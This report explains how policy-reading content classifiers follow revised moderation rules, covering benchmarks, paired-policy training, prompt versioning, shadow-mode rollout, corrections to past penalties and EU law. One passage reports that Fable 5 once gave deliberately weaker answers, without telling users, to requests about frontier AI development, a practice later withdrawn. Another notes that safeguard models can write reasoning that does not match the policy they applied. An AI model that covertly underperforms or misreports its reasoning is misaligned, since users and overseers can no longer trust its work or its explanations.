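The Policy Shift Score leaves out cases that have no partner with the opposite label. On policies that were new to PolicyShiftGuard-7B, the model scored 70.4 against 55.9 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but Gemini was more accurate over all cases, at 78.3% against 69.9%. People got 90% of these cases right. A team choosing a classifier needs both the score and the accuracy, since a model that responds well to edits can still make many ordinary mistakes.

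### Training on pairs of policies

Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, in two stages. In the first, it learned to apply policies whose order and identifying codes changed at random, so it couldn't rely on a rule always being in the same place. In the second, it trained on pairs of prompts with the same image, where one prompt's policy forbids the image and the other's permits it.

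Ordinary training treats the two prompts as separate examples. Song and colleagues added a loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, that depends on the difference between them:

loss = max(0, m − [s(forbidding policy) − s(permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the answer "violating", and m is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. Suppose m is 2. If the scores are 3.0 and 2.8, the loss is 1.8. If the scores are 4 and 1, their difference is larger than the margin, so the loss is zero.

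A model that uses only the image gives both prompts the same score, so its loss is m. Raising or lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so training can reduce it only by making the score depend on the policy.

The second stage raised the 7B model's F1 score from 72.9% to 76.9%. When the researchers removed this loss but kept the rest of the stage, the score instead fell to 59.2%, so the extra examples made the model worse without the loss that compares them.

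The second stage lowered the model's Policy Shift Score from 83.1 to 73.8 on kinds of policy covered in the first stage, but raised it from 57.5 to 70.4 on new policies. This is probably a good trade-off for a company that expects to revise its rules. But the evidence covers only still images and English policies written in a standard format, so the results may not apply to long conversations or legalistic documents.

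### Deleting the rule that was broken

A simpler test is to delete a rule and see whether the classifier still enforces it. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took content that broke a rule in the supplied policy and deleted only that rule. The correct verdict was then "safe", because no remaining rule forbade the content.

Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B switched in only 36%, although Hoover and colleagues had trained it specifically to apply custom policies. In the other cases, DynaGuard-8B was presumably reacting to the content or to another rule that didn't really apply.

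Li and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that specialised training had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. They compared DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B rather than Qwen3-8B, the model from which Hoover and colleagues trained it. Qwen3-4B also had an F1 score of only 27% with the full policy, against 57% for DynaGuard, and a model that misses many violations may be more likely to label something safe after the rule is removed. Even so, DynaGuard's 36% is a poor result for a classifier whose main advantage is that users can edit its rules.

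The researchers also reordered the rules without changing their content, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Moving a paragraph in a company's policy could therefore change more verdicts than actually revising its rules.

The chat service can adapt the rule-removal test to its exemption by running 200 newly permitted messages through the classifier twice, first with the old policy in the prompt and then with the new one. Suppose the classifier blocks 180 of them under the old policy and 150 under the new one. It allows only 50 under the new policy, so it can be right under both policies for at most 25% of the messages. The edit had some effect, but the classifier still mostly applies the old rule, even though nobody trained it on the service's old labels.

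### Exceptions and unfamiliar rules

Real policies contain dozens of rules, and many of them modify each other. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can handle such policies. They paired each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies. The first contains rules that a model can judge separately. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make acceptable behaviour a violation. The third has a similar structure but expresses its rules in terms of an invented framework, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety policies.

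The model has to list every rule the conversation breaks. The main score averages four levels of strictness. If a conversation breaks six rules, two levels require a perfect list, and the other two allow one missing rule and one wrong addition. Zhang and colleagues tested some models both with the whole policy and with a single rule at a time, together with any other rules that affect it.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework | Average |
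|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 64.5% | 69.9% | 32.1% | 55.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% | 23.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 65.3% | 64.7% | 27.2% | 52.4% |

GPT-5.5 had the best average of the 12 models that judged whole policies. Its lists were completely correct for 54% of the conversations with separate rules and 35% of those with exceptions and conditions. Some of that drop is due to length, because the first set of policies averages 16 rules and the second averages 29. A model that judged 96% of individual rules correctly, with independent mistakes, would get a perfect list for about half of the shorter policies and just under a third of the longer ones. GPT-5.5 may therefore have handled exceptions almost as well as ordinary rules. A service that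 only needs to know whether to block a message would probably get better results than these scores suggest.

The share of perfect lists fell much further for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, from 39% to 2%, and length alone doesn't explain the drop. If its accuracy on individual rules had not changed, about 18% of its lists would still have been perfect. Its score recovered when it received one rule at a time, so it seems able to apply individual rules but not to handle how they combine in a long document.

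To judge rules one at a time, though, the chat service would have to run the model 29 times for each message, once for each of its 29 rules. Someone also has to match exceptions to rules and update those matches whenever the policy changes.

When policies had exceptions, most models made most of their mistakes on the exceptions. A common mistake was applying an exception because of a single phrase, despite other evidence that it didn't fit. In the chat service, a message threatening a real neighbour could get through because it mentions "my novel". The service could put the ban and its one exemption in a separate short prompt, without the rest of the policy.

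The correct answers in SafePyramid came mostly from votes among AI models. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed, but nobody measured how well people do on the full task. A perfect score may not be realistic. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-5.5.

### Results on Bluesky's policy

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on Bluesky's rules, using 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60, GPT-5.6 had 0.41, and Bluesky's own moderation system had 0.22. The exact figures are uncertain because only 27 of the posts were unsafe. More than two thirds of the posts GPT-5.6 flagged were safe, which would be a serious problem if Bluesky removed flagged posts automatically.

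The models flagged far too many posts when given only short descriptions of the labels. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. This is good evidence that current general models use policy text.

Llama Guard didn't benefit in the same way. Its F1 score was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap. This result and Llama Guard 4's score on PolicyShiftBench suggest that a model trained heavily on one taxonomy can remain a fixed-policy classifier even if its prompt has a space for custom rules.

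Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 were also asked to quote the parts of the policy that supported their verdicts on posts Bluesky had moderated. Gemma 4 left half of the 177 rules uncited, and Qwen3.5 left 47% uncited. Many of those rules may not have applied to the posts. But a company that edits a rule its classifier never cites should check whether the edit has any effect.

### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning usually helps general models follow a policy. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 points higher than at its lowest on SafePyramid's exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points higher on the invented frameworks. The setting made little difference for separate rules. On PolicyShiftBench, reasoning raised one Qwen model's Policy Shift Score from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also increased the time per case from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds.

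Models trained specifically to apply a written policy seem to need reasoning less. DynaGuard-8B had an F1 score of 73.1% on its own benchmark with reasoning and 72.5% without. Song and colleagues' 7B model had an F1 score of 64.6% when they trained it to reason in writing and 76.9% when they didn't.

Several developers let operators choose how much the classifier reasons. SingGuard has a fast mode, a slow mode that goes through the rules one by one, and a hybrid mode that reasons only on cases the model flags as needing it. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes an NVIDIA model that accepts a custom policy and has an optional reasoning mode for audits. Li and colleagues trained their model, LPG-4B, to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that it doesn't write out. It ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning and was more accurate on their tests.

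Slow reasoning suits the chat service's appeals and borderline messages better than its live traffic. The explanation doesn't prove that the classifier followed the policy. OpenAI warns that its gpt-oss-safeguard models can invent content in their reasoning, including statements that don't match the policy they were asked to apply. If a verdict changes when the service deletes the fiction exemption from the policy, that is stronger evidence that the classifier used the exemption than a mention of it in the explanation.

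### The prompt is another copy of the policy

A policy-reading classifier often receives a different text from the one the company publishes. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the models can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 English words) work best. Meta's moderation policy has more than 26,000 words, so someone would have to condense or split it, then revise that version whenever the original changes.

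Majumdar and colleagues found the opposite. The models they tested did better when given much more of Bluesky's 3,000-word policy. The difference may come from the models, since large general models probably handle long prompts better than gpt-oss-safeguard does. SafePyramid's results also suggest this. A team should test a short and a long version of its policy on its own gold set before choosing.

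Prompts can also contain stale labels. OpenAI recommends including four to six short examples close to the boundary between acceptable and violating content, and these are especially likely to need new labels when the boundary moves. If the chat service adds its exemption but keeps an example that labels a battle scene "violating", the example contradicts the rule, and the classifier may follow the example instead.

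The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes priority when two conflict. For example, the chat service's fiction exemption might conflict with its ban on real threats. Where the policy is unclear, a human reviewer might use common sense, but a model might interpret it differently from one message to the next.

*Case as Judge* (2026) points out that minor changes in wording or presentation can alter a language model's decisions about unchanged content. Correcting a policy's grammar has no effect on a fixed-policy classifier, but it could change the verdicts of one that reads the policy. The service should therefore number every version of the prompt and store that number with each verdict.

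Before using a new version of the prompt, an operator can run the old and new prompts on the same few thousand stored messages and have people read the ones where the verdict changed. Running the old prompt twice shows how many verdicts change by chance.

The same comparison can help a company that never deploys a policy-reading classifier. OpenAI suggests running a draft policy through gpt-oss-safeguard to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples. The chat service could discover in an afternoon that its draft exempts threats written as stories, before its reviewers relabel anything.

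### Choosing between the two kinds

For complex risks, OpenAI still recommends considering a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels. In its user guide, it expects a classifier trained on even thousands of examples to outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on the task it was trained for. OpenAI has little reason to undersell its own product, so these statements deserve some weight, but they compare the models under a stable policy. The trained classifier performs worst after a policy revision, until someone retrains it.

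How often a company revises its policy can therefore decide the matter. Suppose the chat service needs six weeks to relabel its data and retrain its classifier after each revision, and that the old classifier wrongly blocks 2,700 messages a day in the meantime. Suppose also that a policy-reading classifier follows every revision at once but, because it is less accurate in general, makes 500 more mistakes a day than an up-to-date trained classifier. The extra mistakes in a year are:

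trained classifier = revisions × 42 days × 2,700 = revisions × 113,400

policy-reading classifier = 365 days × 500 = 182,500

The trained classifier makes fewer extra mistakes than the policy-reading one with one such revision a year, but more with two. A service that revises its rules every few months would be better off with the policy-reading classifier, while one whose rules on a subject haven't changed for years would probably do better to keep the trained one.

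This calculation assumes that the policy-reading classifier follows the new text. If it ignored the exemption for half of the 2,700 messages, it would make another 1,350 mistakes a day, or about 490,000 a year, far more than the 182,500 from its lower general accuracy. The company would not have scheduled retraining to fix them, because it would believe that the edit had worked. It is therefore more important to test whether verdicts change with the policy than to gain a few points of F1.

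Cost and delay usually rule out using a large model to check every message. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to run Gemini 3.5 on 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, checking the chat service's million daily messages would cost about $12,000 a day. The service could spend less, since text messages should be cheaper to check than posts with images, and it could run a small model such as CoPE itself. A conventional classifier would still cost much less.

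Most services should combine the two, as OpenAI does. Checking only the 10,000 messages a day that the old classifier blocks would cost the chat service about $120 at the same price. The service could start on the day of the revision, once the model had passed the paired test on newly permitted messages, and continue until the trained classifier had been updated to match the revised policy.

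## Switching over and correcting past decisions

Once the chat service has a retrained classifier, it still has to switch over to it, and the order of the steps matters. For example, if engineers clear a cache before the switch, the old classifier will refill it with outdated verdicts.

### Setting the date

The service first has to set the date when the new policy takes effect. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revision on 8 October that took effect on 12 November, 35 days later. For its previous revision, in 2025, Anthropic gave 31 days' notice.

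Five weeks would be tight for the chat service. Relabelling its violence messages took 4.5 reviewer-weeks with the least labour-intensive method, so two reviewers would need more than two of the five weeks before anyone could retrain the classifier. The work should start when the text is final, even if the announcement comes later.

Users mainly need notice of new prohibitions, because people whose business depends on a practice that is about to be banned need time to stop. A novelist doesn't need five weeks' warning that battle scenes will be allowed. The service could therefore stop enforcing a dropped rule as soon as its systems are ready, and wait until the later date to enforce new rules.

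Anthropic's revision dropped some rules and added others on the same date. It lifted a broad ban on personalised campaign targeting, which had hindered work such as nonprofits writing voting information in different languages, according to Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic*. It also banned sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. This new rule required little switching over. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude's ability to end conversations "will remain the primary enforcement mechanism", and some Claude models had had that ability since August 2025, more than a year before the rule.

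Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the revision also lets Anthropic act against users it only suspects of breaking the policy. The old text let it act if it learned that they had broken the policy. The new text also adds warnings and limits to the possible penalties, so Anthropic can respond more mildly when it is unsure.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now also states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". This is a good principle to follow during a changeover. If the chat service suspends accounts after five blocks, a novelist could lose an account in an afternoon because of a classifier the service knows is out of date. Until the switch is complete, blocks for violence shouldn't count towards a suspension unless a person has checked them against the new policy.

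### Running both classifiers

Before the new classifier decides anything, the service can run it on live messages alongside the old one and act only on the old one's verdicts. Engineers call this shadow mode. Suppose the new classifier also catches 90% of real violations but blocks only 10% of fiction and news. A day's results might look like this:

| Messages | Blocked by both | Blocked only by the old classifier | Blocked only by the new classifier |
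|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 6,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Fiction and news | 300 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Other permitted messages | 800 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 7,100 | 2,900 | 500 |

Reviewers should read a sample from each of the last two columns. Among 300 messages that only the old classifier blocked, they would find about 250 that are fiction or news, which the revision was meant to allow, and about 30 real violations that the new classifier would let through. Messages that only the new classifier blocks need more explanation, because a revision that narrows the policy gives no reason to block anything new. Of those 500 messages, 200 are new mistakes, probably side effects of retraining.

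Comparing verdicts can't reveal mistakes that both classifiers make, such as blocking the same 300 stories and news reports. The service still needs its random sample of all blocked messages to find these mistakes.

Shadow mode also can't show how users will react to the new classifier. When the service blocks a message, the user may rephrase it or leave, so the new classifier scores conversations that the old one's decisions have shaped. A live test is needed to find out what happens without the old classifier.

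### Switching a share of the traffic

The live test can start with 1% of users. If it used 1% of messages instead, the same person might have one chapter accepted and a similar one blocked a minute later.

For these users, the old classifier moves into shadow mode. It would block about 29 messages a day that the new one passes, few enough for reviewers to read them all. They should find about three real violations a day, or 21 a week.

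The service should write down its rollback condition before the test starts, because a team that has spent months on a classifier will be tempted to explain away bad results. The condition could be that reviewers find more than 40 of these violations in a week. Chance alone would almost never push the number from 21 to 40, but if the new classifier's recall were 80% instead of 90%, reviewers would find nearly 70.

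A rollback condition based on the block rate would be a mistake. The new classifier blocks 24% fewer messages than the old one, so an alarm set for a 10% fall would go off because the repair had worked. Rolling back to the old classifier alone would also bring back the old policy, so the service needs a better fallback, such as the old classifier with a second check for fiction and news.

Each week that the test stays at 1%, the old classifier blocks about 16,600 fiction and news messages that the new one would have passed, unless the second check is already running. After a good first week, the service could expand the new classifier to 10% of users and then to everyone.

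### Clearing out the old verdicts

From the start of the live test, the service should log the policy version, classifier version, threshold and action taken for every decision. The action needs its own field because the same verdict can lead to different actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an example from Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. When one of its new classifiers is triggered in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead and the user is told. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a stated category, unless they have set up a fallback.

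During the live test, users on the new classifier need a separate cache, or they will keep receiving the old classifier's stored verdicts. Engineers can delete the old cache once everyone has moved to the new classifier.

For match banks, the service should first stop the old classifier from adding entries and then recheck the items banked under the changed rule. Meta can set a bank either to act only on new uploads or to scan content already on the platform. After a revision that forbids more, starting with new uploads is safer, because one wrong entry could otherwise remove years of old posts at once. Smaller models that copy the old classifier should be retrained last, because they learn from the new classifier's verdicts.

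Before retiring the old classifier, engineers should find out what else uses it, such as a dashboard or another team's training job. They should then cut off its access to live traffic but keep a copy with its threshold and settings, because somebody may have to explain one of its decisions months later.

### Decisions that were wrong at the time

Suppose the new policy took effect six weeks before the switch was complete, and the service had no second check. In that time, the old classifier blocked 113,400 fiction and news messages that the new policy allowed. These decisions were already mistakes when the service made them, so correcting them doesn't mean applying the policy retroactively.

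The service should correct penalties before restoring old messages, because a suspension still affects the account's owner, while restoring a six-week-old chat message is unlikely to help its author. If the service suspends accounts after five violations, and three of an account's five were for battle scenes that no longer count, only two remain and the service should reinstate the account. An account with twelve violations, three of them for violence, would still have nine without those three, so reviewers can leave its messages until later.

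If the service deletes messages, it can't delay this work for long. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models, partly to help it find false positives, and then deletes the data in almost all cases. With the same limit, the chat service would have lost 32,400 of the wrongly blocked messages by the day of the switch, so it should begin reviewing penalties as soon as the new policy takes effect.

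If a message is no longer available, reviewers can't determine whether it was a story or a threat. Cancelling every penalty for violence would be too lenient, because 63% of the blocks were correct even under the new policy. The service could cancel warnings, since cancelling one by mistake does little harm, and let suspended users explain what they had written.

### Old decisions and new rules

Decisions made before the effective date are harder to handle, because the service correctly applied the policy in force at the time. There is a good case for leaving them alone. People can follow only the rules that exist when they write, and those who obeyed an unpopular rule may resent seeing others excused for breaking it. Reopening years of decisions would also take reviewers away from current ones.

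One reason to correct past decisions is that a removal continues for as long as the post stays down. If a platform now permits a cartoon, it makes little sense to keep last year's copy hidden while anyone can upload the same cartoon today. The same reasoning applies to a post that the platform allowed before it added a rule against it, because the post may harm people who see it now as much as a new one would.

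These arguments are strongest for different decisions, so a platform can use more than one rule. The current policy should decide whether content is visible today. Whether someone deserved a penalty depends on the policy when they acted, so a platform shouldn't punish anyone under a later rule. It should, however, lift a continuing penalty if the conduct is now allowed. Criminal law in the EU works similarly. Article 49 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing people for acts that weren't crimes when they committed them, but gives them the benefit of a lighter penalty introduced later.

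A platform that adds a rule would then remove old posts that break it, starting with those that still get the most views, but would not penalise the users who posted them. A platform that drops a rule would restore posts removed under it when users ask, and look for the others as time allows.

Dropping a rule does not justify reversing its penalties in bulk. Suppose Anthropic had suspended an account in September 2026 for personalised campaign messages. The targeting might have been acceptable since November, but Digital Trends notes that using deception or people's personal data to target voters is still forbidden. Someone would have to review the account before restoring it.

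Sometimes the old and new rules give the same result, as a majority of the Oversight Board found for two posts about transgender people on Meta's platforms. Trying both rules is an easy first step for any disputed decision, if the old text is available. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), for example, is still online, marked as replaced and showing its effective date of 6 June 2024. The exact date matters because Rijo lists another version that took effect only 20 days later.

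### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that carry or host users' content to tell users about any significant change to their terms, but it sets no general notice period. Services can notify users by email, as Anthropic promises to do for customers when it updates its Usage Policy.

Under Article 17, a service that removes content or suspends an account for breaking its terms must give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the term, explain why the content breaks it and disclose any use of automation in the decision. A service that logs only "violence, score 0.95" would struggle to write this statement after the policy has changed.

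Article 20 gives users of online platforms, apart from most small ones, at least six months to complain about a decision. After a policy revision, a platform will therefore receive complaints about decisions made under the old policy for months. It can't decide these complaints by automated means alone, so its reviewers need to know both versions. The platform must reverse a removal if the complaint gives it enough reason to consider that the content is neither illegal nor incompatible with its terms. The present tense arguably points to the current terms, but the article doesn't address revisions directly.

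The complaint rules may not apply to a private chat with an AI model, because the Act defines online platforms as services that spread users' content to the public. They are still a reasonable standard for the chat service to adopt.

### Starting strict and loosening later

When OpenAI launches a model with strict policies and relaxes them later, people with harmless requests are worse off in the meantime. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5, and its record gives some idea of how long it can take to relax the policies.

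When Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June 2026, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, then answered instead. This made each mistake less disruptive than a refusal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch the day after launch. The question soon stopped doing so.

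Under one safeguard, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer, without telling the user, if a request seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. After an outcry, Anthropic announced late on the day after launch that it would visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic could change the action this quickly because it didn't have to teach the classifier a new policy first. But the change made the classifier's task harder. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

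Anthropic took two months to reduce the false positives in biology. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe exempt, harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. If those tests resemble real use, about 85% of such switches since June affected requests that the August classifier would allow. Requests that could serve both research and weapons, such as those in virology, still go to the weaker model.

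Safeguards can also become stricter over time. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after suspending it, a new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

Anthropic argues that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic. This is a strong argument for starting with strict classifiers in areas where one missed request could help someone build a weapon, because no later correction would undo the harm.

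The case for starting strict is much weaker for the chat service's battle scenes. The second check described earlier would release about eight permitted messages for each extra violation it let through. Leaving it off until the new classifier is ready therefore makes sense only if one missed violation is at least as bad as eight wrongly blocked messages. A service that does start strict should set a date for reviewing that choice and have people read a sample of what it blocks until then. Without that sample, it will have little evidence for loosening the rules at the review.
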